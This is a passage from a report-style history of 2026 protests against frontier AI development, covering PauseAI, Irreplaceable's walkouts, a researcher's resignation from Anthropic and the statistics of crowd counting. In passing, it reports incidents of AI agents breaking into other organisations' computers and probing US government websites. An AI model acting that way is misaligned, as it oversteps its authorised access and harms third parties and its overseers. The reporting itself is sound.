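Some of the first protests after the break-in were about other issues. On 10 August more than 30 students rallied at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, and some occupied its front lobby. Police arrested 13 of them after two hours, according to the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that helped organise the protest. The students' signs read "OpenAI Bought My Senator". Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) quoted them on jobs, clean drinking water and the AI industry's election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterms.

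The sit-in is outside this history because a company could meet most of those complaints and keep training stronger models. It does show that many young people had reasons unrelated to rogue agents to be angry with OpenAI.

Four days later, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, called it the local stop of a national campaign against AI expansion. Most people would not have understood the joke a month earlier. There seems to be no published count of the protesters, and it is unclear whether they wanted a pause or had a broader complaint about the industry.

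### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In the most widely shared line, he wrote that AI's own builders seriously think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

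Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen Jacob Coxon's posts, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million views. One person can view a post several times, so the two figures measure different things, but both are far larger than the audience for any protest covered in this report.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Senior employees rarely say this about their own company's main project, and Hubinger's statements made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as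 a crank.

Coxon's claims were more limited than some headlines. He told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" from current models, which at worst might hack into infrastructure and do a lot of damage. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, the "take-off" that Joseph Miller worried about outside Google DeepMind in 2023. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected it would have to as the pressure grew.

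IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that the researcher thought incidents like the one at Hugging Face were "warning shots" that made it easier to imagine a deal between American companies to slow down. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' abilities might be needed, which was much the same as what PauseAI had been asking for over more than three years.

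### Sign-ups and Downing Street

The Guardian's *Pull the plug* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week, then jumped to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin at about the same time.

Coxon's resignation brought in nearly seven times as many volunteers a week as a swarm of agents attacking a company. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who read his posts in September had already had two months of alarming news. But his warning was also much easier to follow. You need to know roughly what an agent and a sandbox are to see why the break-in mattered, whereas anyone can understand a man who built these systems saying that they might kill you.

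The surge had not reached every country. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, an article on the Croatian news site srednja.hr that repeated the Guardian's figures, noted that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia.

In London, PauseAI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on Tuesday 15 September. Foot gave no figure for the crowd, but reported that "tens of thousands" of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. This probably measures something different from the Guardian's figure of 681, which was a count of volunteers across PauseAI's network. Foot did not explain what people had signed up for, and it may have been a mailing list.

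Foot also mentioned warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. This seems to combine a statement by Coxon, who gave a date but no probability, with one by Hubinger, who gave a probability for the next ten years, to 2036.

Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that without a pause "10 per cent is somewhat optimistic". He did not expect extinction, because he thought people would realise how dangerous AI was and stop. He listed agents taking down power plants or compromising the banking system among the things that might happen first. He also argued that a pause was easier to ask for than action on climate change, because nobody would have to use less energy. A pause is certainly easier on the public, but it is a much bigger sacrifice for a company whose whole business depends on having the best model, and such companies would have to agree to it.

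On the day of the protest, Louise Haigh, the deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, told a trade union conference in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of the technology, by which she meant the industry rather than the protesters. She said the government was "ready to work with international partners" on safety, but she did not offer a pause or, as far as Foot reported, any new law.

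When Miller handed out flyers at Brixton tube station, people came up to talk to him every few minutes, and he called it the easiest flyering PauseAI had ever done. They mostly worried about pupils who no longer learned to think and colleagues who did sloppy work, rather than extinction. Young people talked more about AI "killing everyone."

In September a member of Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK's partner in the February march, climbed onto a chair at an AI conference in London and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best "completely incompetent". A video of it got 153,000 likes on Instagram.

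### 17 September: Dreamforce and City Hall

Stop the AI Race's next march was well timed. About 43,000 people were in San Francisco for Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where the speakers included Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Coxon had resigned nine days earlier, and OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

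The day before the march, Max Blair, one of the organisers, told KTVU he was glad that politicians and the heads of the companies were starting to push for control of the technology. He said this needed "a groundswell of public support" and hoped many people would come (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

He did not get them. In the station's updated report, Torrez (2026) counted "about two dozen" protesters on Thursday morning. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* gave "dozens". More people may have joined along the way, or this may be a looser description of the same crowd. Either figure is a small fraction of the July crowd, probably in good part because this march began at 9 am on a working day and the July one was on a Saturday.

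The marchers walked from OpenAI to Anthropic's offices next to the conference and then to City Hall. There they asked Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local emergency over AI. They also called for a pause until stronger safeguards were in place, for a global treaty to limit what AI systems can do, and for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. They chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement.

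The request to City Hall was new, and appealed to officials who might listen after three years in which the companies mostly had not. But a city can do little about frontier training, because the data centres are elsewhere and the relevant rules are national or international. A declaration would mainly have drawn press coverage, though perhaps a lot of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Neither Lurie nor the board seems to have answered.

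Guido Reichstadter, who had chained OpenAI's doors and fasted outside Anthropic, spoke at City Hall. KTVU's *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems had committed what would be 17 felonies if humans had done it, and that nobody had been arrested or charged. Reichstadter himself had gone to jail for returning to OpenAI's headquarters, and his fellow blockader Wynd Kaufmyn had started a jail sentence a month before. The cases differ, however, because the protesters meant to block the doors, whereas prosecutors would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew about their agents.

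Reichstadter added that "the next step is bodies in the street". Given his long record of nonviolence, he most likely meant people turning out to protest, but it was a careless phrase to use that month. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti about burning data centres. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, told the Guardian that more people could be drawn to violence if demands for accountability went unmet. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, thinks even gluing yourself to a road is "extremely counterproductive", because it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminals.

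People at the conference were calmer, but some had a milder version of the same worry. One attendee, Doug Keir, told KTVU that people like him cared about keeping their data secure and making sure an agent did what they asked. The agents in July had failed in both respects.

### Is the alarm manufactured?

Critics made two versions of this charge, one of which was about the protesters. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) mocked the San Francisco march, the balloons in Bellevue and a protest in Poland. She wrote that the march was on a Friday, but it was on a Thursday, and she treated a protest from mid-August as part of the same wave.

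On 7 September, about 30 robots stood outside the digital ministry in Warsaw and waved flags while loudspeakers played slogans such as "Defend workplaces". According to The Straits Times' *Robots take to Warsaw streets to protest rampant AI* (2026), the organiser was an initiative called Democratism, which wants a debate about AI and jobs. InternetUA's *У Варшаві роботів залучили до акції за регулювання ШІ* (2026), drawing on the website Notes from Poland, reported that a company that rents out robots for events had started Democratism. Its representative, Grzegorz Kulisz, admitted that the campaign was also good public relations, though he said he was worried about the lack of rules. The initiative's website had 61 signatures.

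That protest really was manufactured, or at least rented. Its organisers wanted retraining and protection for workers, so it was also not a protest against frontier AI. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, came out and told them that his ministry shared their concerns. Most of the protesters in this history have never had that much agreement from a minister.

T-shirts and signs are normal at any demonstration, so they don't show that anyone manufactured a panic in San Francisco, and an attempt to do so would probably have drawn more than two dozen people. Critics have better reason to question the funding. Pull the Plug's organisers say that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds the group, and the Guardian reported that tech insiders fund several other campaigns. Such a donor might be frightened by what they see at work, but they might also have a stake in one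 company and a grudge against another, and nobody can check while they remain anonymous.

In the other version of the charge, sceptics told Foot that the companies' warnings might be a marketing ploy or part of political brinkmanship between the United States and China. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors.

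Miller found the suspicion "totally understandable" but wrong. "I wish it was a hoax but I don't think so," he said, pointing out that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk. This is a decent answer, since plenty of those scientists have nothing to sell, but it reveals little about the motives of people who do.

Coxon's resignation is harder for the sceptics to explain as advertising. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees receive no stock until they have stayed for six, so he left with none and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. The break-ins are also hard to see as advertising, because customers who read that a company's agents attacked a stranger's computers may well wonder what the agents would do to theirs. Coxon's resignation is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe, but much weaker evidence that they are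 right about the end of the decade.

### What the companies said in September

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

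These were the same three men whom Trazzi had asked for a promise in March. All three had now said publicly that the industry should slow down, which would have been hard to imagine when five people protested outside Microsoft in Brussels. But none is reported to have made the promise. "Pacing" development can mean releasing a stronger model every nine months instead of every six, while the marchers wanted companies to stop training stronger models. An evaluator inside a company can tell the public what is going on but may not have the power to halt anything. Amodei's second step came closest to the marchers' demand, because both assume that companies can only slow down together.

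The Associated Press reported that by 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The pause went further than a conditional promise because OpenAI did not wait for its rivals, but it was weaker in that OpenAI would decide for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

The protesters do not deserve credit for any of this. OpenAI tied its pause to the behaviour of its own agents, and Amodei faced a former employee who was appearing widely on news programmes and a senior employee who agreed with him. Those facts are enough to explain what happened, and the couple of dozen people on Howard Street add little to the explanation. The protests may have made the idea of a pause more familiar over the years, as Holly Elmore had hoped in 2024, but nobody has shown that they did.

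Other executives disagreed with Amodei. Huang said no new regulation was needed, and Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, thought companies should follow existing rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. Zuckerberg's view matters more to Trazzi's demand than Huang's or Benioff's, because Meta could block a conditional pause by refusing to join.

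The companies were also asking for rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, and Trazzi told the marchers a week later that industry leaders had gone to the US government and been turned down. At the end of the month, President Trump said he wanted AI companies to "self-police". On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with him that covered internal controls and outside auditors but did not require any of them to slow down.

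## October to December 2026: walkouts in 50 cities and new marches in London

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a freeze on AI development. Roughly as many had marched there in September, but this time people also walked out of classes or rallied elsewhere in the United States, in 50 or more places by most accounts. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a campaign less than two months old that had recruited heavily from the climate movement.

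### Where Irreplaceable came from

KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had founded Irreplaceable. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate group 350.org and later worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026).

When Irreplaceable launched in late August, it complained about lost jobs, threats to children's safety and rising electricity bills, and accused technology executives of building "a doomsday machine". It promised to win Americans a say in how AI gets used, a stake in the economy it creates, and a slowdown. The "slowdown" was closer to a ban, since it meant preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks.

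Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposed recruiting supporters in 2026, assembling a coalition in 2027, pressing candidates in the 2028 election and having binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. That timetable was sensible for a federal law that President Trump did not want, but slow for anyone who thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By October, Irreplaceable was demanding a freeze "now". Its call for the walkout quoted Jacob Coxon, who had given that warning about AI when he resigned from Anthropic in September. His resignation probably explains the group's greater urgency.

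Other climate organisers made the same move. Humans in Control (HIC), which builds grassroots support for AI safeguards, joined the walkout as a partner. It had appointed Jon Warnow, another co-founder of 350.org, as its executive director on 10 August. Bill McKibben, the climate writer who started 350.org with Warnow and Aroneanu, wrote on 6 October that people should "pull the plug" on AI as far as they still could.

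McKibben's *A human environmentalism* mentioned pollution, jobs and the chance that AI kills most of humanity, but it was mainly about meaning. He argued that people are defined by their limits and by their struggle against them, so a technology that removed those limits would be a tragedy. Sam Kirchner had made much the same argument outside OpenAI in 2024, when hardly anyone in the climate movement was paying attention.

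### Was it really a movement of outsiders?

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* argued that Irreplaceable was less of a grassroots campaign than it looked. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Protos reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to look after about a dozen campuses each, and that the campaign did not name its donors. Jeremy Ornstein, who led the rally outside OpenAI, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had said that Irreplaceable originated from the center.

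Protos, which mostly covers cryptocurrency, padded the article with the crimes of Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto fraudster who was once a devoted effective altruist. Those crimes have no bearing on a student walkout in 2026. Unions and political campaigns also pay organisers, and nobody has shown that the students who turned up were insincere.

The link to the Center for AI Safety matters more. If the fellowship's founder was right, people who already feared extinction helped set up a campaign that outsiders could lead, so the outsiders did not take up the demand entirely by themselves. There is nothing wrong with this, and PauseAI had been trying to reach outsiders for years. But a campaign that objects to a handful of rich people deciding the future in private ought to say who funds it.

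Some groups on the left rejected talk of extinction. In New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026), the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America invited people to a City Council hearing on AI on 5 October. The branch blamed the hearing on "a media firestorm" started by a researcher and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and told the council to protect New Yorkers from "real harms, right now".

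### A freeze and a pause

The word "freeze" comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts how Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had opposed one weapon at a time with technical arguments that most people avoided, but anyone could understand a call to stop. An estimated one million people rallied for a freeze in New York's Central Park in June 1982.

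Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* told supporters that experts had called Forsberg's nuclear freeze naive, and that after the march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." This is a flattering account, since the two governments never agreed to the freeze. In 1987, five years after the march, they signed a treaty to destroy one class of missiles, which was a real achievement but much less than the marchers had asked for. Historians still argue about how much the protests had to do with it.

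Forsberg's proposal also bound both sides, whereas Irreplaceable addressed its demand to Congress, which can stop companies in the United States but not in China. The group quoted Senator Bernie Sanders and linked to a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A national law would be a big step, and probably a necessary one given how many leading developers are American. But PauseAI wrote in its *Theory of Change*, "We need an international pause. That's the whole point of our movement."

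The freeze and the pause would also end under different conditions. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, based on information from Irreplaceable, reported that the freeze would last until the public had a voice in how companies develop and use AI. The protesters also wanted safeguards against catastrophe and a share of the economic benefits. PauseAI's pause would end when developers could show that stronger models were safe.

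If a company proved that its next model was harmless, PauseAI would have no reason to stop the company from training it, but many of Irreplaceable's supporters would still want to know who would lose their jobs and who would get the money. If Congress gave the public a vote on AI and a share of the profits, the public could still vote to carry on before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence. Someone mainly afraid of extinction would therefore care almost entirely about how strict the safeguards were, and Irreplaceable had not spelled them out as PauseAI had in its 2024 treaty proposal.

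Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, might mind this less than expected. He has written that the "real product" of PauseAI's work is a large number of people who understand catastrophic risks, and that the group organises around the word "pause" because a movement needs one clear and simple demand. "Freeze" is just as clear and simple.

Yet PauseAI was not among the 22 partner organisations that Irreplaceable listed four days before the walkout. The list included Michaël Trazzi's Stop the AI Race, the Women's March, National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the environmental group Food & Water Watch and the Sunrise Movement, whose members had occupied OpenAI's Washington lobby in August. Most of these organisations had never taken part in a protest against frontier AI.

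### Fifty places on one Tuesday

Sources differ on what the figure of 50 counts. KQED reported rallies in 50 "cities and college campuses". UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying the French broadcaster France 24, reported protests in more than 50 cities. Fox 5 DC gave a figure of more than 50 campuses before the event, and WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that more than 50 locations were "expected to participate".

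Irreplaceable's list had more entries than cities, since Boston University, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts Boston were listed separately but are all in Boston. The similar numbers probably all come from Irreplaceable's own forecast, and nobody appears to have checked afterwards how many walkouts took place. Four days beforehand, many entries on the list, from the University of Arkansas to Leesburg in Georgia, still read "Details coming soon". Local reporters did find protesters in San Francisco, Boston, Tallahassee, three places in Colorado and a suburb of New York, so the event was clearly national. But it was smaller than the organisers had hoped, since Protos had reported a plan for walkouts at more than 100 colleges.

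Only two of these reports give even a rough crowd size. KQED put the crowd outside OpenAI at about two dozen, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported "dozens" of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If 50 places had each drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, several times the largest earlier march. That total is only a guess, because a large campus could have drawn hundreds and some of the listed walkouts may have drawn nobody.

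Turnout in San Francisco was surprisingly low, given that OpenAI and Anthropic are based there and Trazzi's campaign had drawn at least 200 people to a march in the city in July. But that march was on a Saturday, and students can walk out of a lecture on a Tuesday more easily than engineers can leave work, since engineers have to explain their absence to a manager. The students may also have had less need to protest outside OpenAI, because what worried them was happening on their own campuses.

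### What people in Colorado wanted

Denver7 covered walkouts in Fort Collins, Golden and Denver. Genevieve Morrison, an environmental engineering student at the Colorado School of Mines, organised the one in Golden. She said students were using AI to do their homework and tests "with impunity", and called AI a new threat to the climate. She also said that computer engineers who had studied for four years now faced employers who either didn't want them or wanted them to talk to a chatbot all day.

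In Denver, people rallied outside the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's electricity companies. The organiser, John Henry Williams, wanted to keep data centres out of Colorado communities. He called for "a statewide moratorium" and for rules on data centres.

The commission was a sensible choice for a protest about data centres because it has a say over the power they use, but it has no say over how OpenAI trains its models. A moratorium in Colorado would mostly send the next data centre to another state, whereas a freeze on AI development is meant to stop training everywhere. Neither organiser mentioned extinction in Denver7's report, but television reporters use only a few quotations, so some people in the crowd may well have been worried about it.

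People elsewhere had other complaints. WTXL reported that students from the activist group Dream Defenders at Florida A&M University were concerned about AI surveillance, and that one of them, Adriana Clanton, complained about software that rejects job applicants before a recruiter has seen them. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, asked for "educators, not ed-tech". David Green, an organiser in Boston, called for a freeze until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, which was closer to Irreplaceable's national demand.

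All of these people could sincerely support a freeze, but most could get what they wanted without one, through a rule against cheating, a law on hiring software or a refusal to let a company build in their county. PauseAI UK had the same difficulty in February, when it marched with artists and opponents of big technology companies. Irreplaceable was trying to build a similar coalition in dozens of places at once, with local organisers who could each choose the focus of their own event. Fox 5 DC's headline referred to a freeze on data centre development, and its report mentioned AI development only further down.

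### The larger movement against data centres

The data-centre protests were already more widespread than any protest against frontier AI. On 18 July 2026, a week after the march in San Francisco, the group Humans First reportedly held 142 rallies in 42 states. That is nearly three times the number of places claimed for the October walkout, but neither figure shows how many people took part.

These protesters were also having some success. According to *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*, an opinion article in Common Dreams sympathetic to the movement, local opposition disrupted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first four months of 2026. By July, New York's governor had imposed a moratorium on the largest new data centres. The article also cited polls in which support for a data centre near one's home fell from 43% to 21% in eight months.

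The results differ because a training run has no neighbours to object and needs no town council's vote, while a data centre is built in a particular place and needs permits. It may also raise the neighbours' bills, and the officials who can refuse it have to face those neighbours at the next election.

The data-centre rallies had a different aim from the protests against frontier AI. A resident who opposes a local data centre has usually won once the company builds it elsewhere, even though the model still gets trained. The two causes do overlap, because training needs enormous data centres and enough refusals would make it slower and more expensive. Irreplaceable clearly hoped to bring them together, and one sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

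### November: a lawsuit, schools and Anthropic's shares

In November, Irreplaceable's education fund turned from Congress to the courts. The fund, Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reported that they accused the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public. The groups' evidence included the summer's rogue-agent incidents and the companies' own statements about catastrophe.

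Using an executive's own warnings against his company is clever, because he would find it hard to dismiss them in court. But a judge would be reluctant to stop the development of a whole technology over harm that might happen. In June, a San Francisco jury had already declined to accept the risk that AI might kill everyone as an excuse for Wynd Kaufmyn's blockade. Unlike her, the groups can point to some harm that has already happened, because companies have now admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

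Meanwhile, students and parents were protesting against AI in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) covered a rally outside Google's New York headquarters, one of seven across the country that day against the company's AI in classrooms. One coalition at the rally wanted a two-year pause on generative AI in the city's public schools. Just over a week earlier, Google had announced that it would switch off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators chose to turn them on. No AI company has made a comparable concession to the people who want to stop frontier training, and the fairly obvious reason is that stopping would threaten its business in a way that changing a default setting does not.

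Nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. "I don't want to be in AI," the student told a local paper, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). The walkout was about eight times the size of the October protest outside OpenAI. Neither it nor the school protests belong in this history, because a school could fix what the students objected to without any developer training fewer models.

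The protests of 19 November were at least partly against frontier AI development. Anthropic's shares began trading that day, after a sale that raised about $81 billion. The Arabic news site El Badil reported that about 30 people gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square, where police arrested several of them, and about three times as many gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The New York protesters carried flags calling for an end to wars and to the US immigration enforcement agency, as well as for a freeze on AI.

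In San Francisco, Sydney von Arx of Ban RSI demanded a global ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own abilities further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that this could develop faster than humans can control it. A ban would be narrower than a pause, because companies could keep training stronger models as long as people did the research, so it might be easier to agree on. But someone would have to decide when a model that helps with programming has begun to improve itself, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to say that its model had not reached that point.

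### 21 November: from the BBC to Downing Street

PauseAI UK held its next march in London on Saturday 21 November. A News reported that hundreds of people gathered near the BBC's offices in central London and walked to Downing Street, carrying signs such as "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, translated one placard as "The stupidest way to die" and another as "It's not too late to regulate".

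Speakers urged the government to prepare stricter rules, according to a news agency's summary of the speeches, though they may well have asked for more. In February, PauseAI had marched past the offices of AI companies and asked their chief executives to support a pause in principle. This time it ended its march at the prime minister's gates. It had good reason to put pressure on the government, because Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI law and an independent regulator, although such a law would not necessarily include a pause.

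Neither report gives a more precise figure than "hundreds", so it is impossible to tell whether this march was larger than February's, which drew about 300. Even a crowd of the same size would suggest growth for PauseAI UK, which was one of several organisers in February and the only one named this time, though some of February's partners may also have attended.

Some of PauseAI's volunteers had changed their lives for the cause by then. Laiba Rehman, who had put her studies at the University of Leicester on hold, told Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she thought AI could cause human extinction within two years. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she said. Rehman, an astrophysics student, had also begun studying biology in the hope of finding a way to extend human life. Nobody quoted from the Colorado walkouts expressed fears like these, and a rule on data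 centres would probably not ease hers.

### Pull the Plug's march, planned for 5 December

Pull the Plug had grown to about 300 members by early October, according to the Guardian, and was using tactics that PauseAI rejects. In one protest, three activists got into a technology industry dinner at a London hotel where a senior Nvidia executive was due to speak. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while the third, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it before, filmed them. She had joined after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so Pull the Plug was attracting people afraid of catastrophe as well as people angry about current AI.

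The group planned its own march for Saturday 5 December, from about noon to 4 pm, and reused the name of the February march, March Against the Machines. It was to start at the BBC's building in Portland Place, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march had also started at the BBC.

Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complained about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, data centres and harm to women, racialised people and trans people. It asked the government to "listen to the people and regulate AI", and invited marchers to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It did not ask for a pause or a freeze, or mention extinction.

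With separate marches, PauseAI's supporters would avoid speeches against big technology companies like those that had annoyed one of them in February, and Pull the Plug's supporters would not have to listen to talk of everyone dying. Each group would also have to draw a crowd without the other's mailing list.

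## How turnout changed and what moved it

Two people protested outside Google DeepMind in May 2023, and marches in London and San Francisco drew several hundred in 2026. Turnout rose unevenly, and two of the smallest San Francisco protests were in the autumn of 2026, when warnings about AI were widely reported.

The table covers the main protests for which somebody gave a figure.

| Date | Place and target | What set it off | Turnout | Who counted |
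|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 19 May 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | No single event | 2 | Foot |
| Tue 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | Microsoft's AI event | 5 | Volpicelli |
| Wed 24 May 2023 | London, Sam Altman | His talk at UCL | About 6 | Kahn |
| Fri 29 Sept 2023 | San Francisco, Meta | Release of model weights | 25 | Elmore, the organiser |
| Sat 21 Oct 2023 | San Francisco, governments and companies | Bletchley summit | 30 to 40 | A participant |
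| Mon 12 Feb 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Deleted military clause | "Dozens" | VentureBeat |
| Mon 13 May 2024 | London, technology ministry | Seoul summit | About 20 | Gordon |
| Mon 13 May 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Seoul summit | About 12 | KQED |
| Mon 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | Late safety report | About 60; about 75; "a few dozen" | A survey of protests; a commenter; Transformer |
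| Mon 23 Feb 2026 | Brussels, European Parliament | PauseAI's own conference | About 100 | PauseAI |
| Sat 28 Feb 2026 | London, OpenAI, Meta and Google | A coalition's call | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| Sat 21 Mar 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | A campaign's call | Nearly 200; "dozens" at the start | Trazzi, the organiser; Campbell |
| Sat 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | A coalition's call | Over 200; about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle; Financial Express |
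| Thu 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco, AI companies and City Hall | Recent warnings and incidents | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Tue 20 Oct 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | National walkout | About two dozen | KQED |
| Thu 19 Nov 2026 | San Francisco, Anthropic | Anthropic's share listing | About 90 | El Badil |
| Sat 21 Nov 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK's call, after the summer's incidents | "Hundreds" | A News |

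### How people count a crowd

None of these figures comes from the police. American officials have had good reason to withhold crowd estimates since the 1990s. Politics Outdoors' *Replaying the numbers game* (2017) reports that the National Park Service, whose estimates the press used to quote, stopped giving them in 1996 after a dispute over the size of the previous year's Million Man March in Washington. In 2017, San Francisco police still kept their own tallies but did not release them.

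The remaining sources are organisers and reporters. Organisers want a big number because it makes the next protest look worth joining. Reporters have less at stake but also less time. Most of the disagreements in the table come from people counting at different moments rather than from exaggeration. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK says his figures are roughly the largest number present at any one time, whereas Pull the Plug counted everyone who came during the day.

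Estimators measure very large crowds by multiplying the area by an assumed density. One estimator quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review looked at a photo of a packed street in Hong Kong and "arbitrarily" allowed 0.8 square metres per person, which gave about 7,000 people in 210 metres of street. Allowing one square metre would have given 5,600. A million protesters would have needed more than 18 miles of streets packed like that at once, so he preferred estimates of about a quarter of a million. This method is unnecessary for a few dozen people on a pavement, but even 300 are hard to count while they are walking.

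The best independent records cover only the United States. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, has logged American protests since the Women's March of January 2017. Its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* tell researchers to include protests of any size, even one person, and to ignore forecasts of turnout. Researchers are also told to convert vague words into the lowest number they allow, so "dozens" becomes 24, "hundreds" becomes 200 and "a few hundred" becomes 300.

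According to the Ash Center's *The Real Numbers* (2024), the researchers then take the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates. That gives 300 for the July march in San Francisco and 300 for the London march in February 2026, which Evans put at 100 and Pull the Plug at 500. Including an Extinction Rebellion volunteer's claim of "thousands", counted as 2,000, would raise the London midpoint to 1,050. The researchers leave out people they consider unreliable. They ignored Donald Trump's claims about his own rallies but accepted Kamala Harris's, because reporters and other witnesses had seen crowds of about the size her campaign claimed.

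These rules work for adding up thousands of protests, where the errors matter less, but not for drawing a growth curve through five or six. "Hundreds" covers anything from 200 to 999, so the November march in London could be plotted as a third smaller than February's (at 200 people) or more than twice as big (at 700).

The San Francisco protests should be in the consortium's data, but it does not appear to have published a tally of protests against AI. Even its general records are incomplete. For January 2017, Good Authority's *January's Women's March brought out more than a million people* reported that 21% of the listed events had no size estimate. It also warned that the press often ignores small protests, and nearly all the protests in this history were small.

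### Crowds, places and sign-ups

People who say the movement is growing often mix up three measures: the size of a single crowd, the number of places that held protests on the same day, and the number of people who signed up for something.

The Ash Center's *Crowd Counting Consortium* distinguishes the size of protests from their geographic spread. It calls the 2017 Women's March the largest single-day demonstration in American history up to then, and the 2018 school walkouts and marches against gun violence the most widespread, with more than 4,400 locations.

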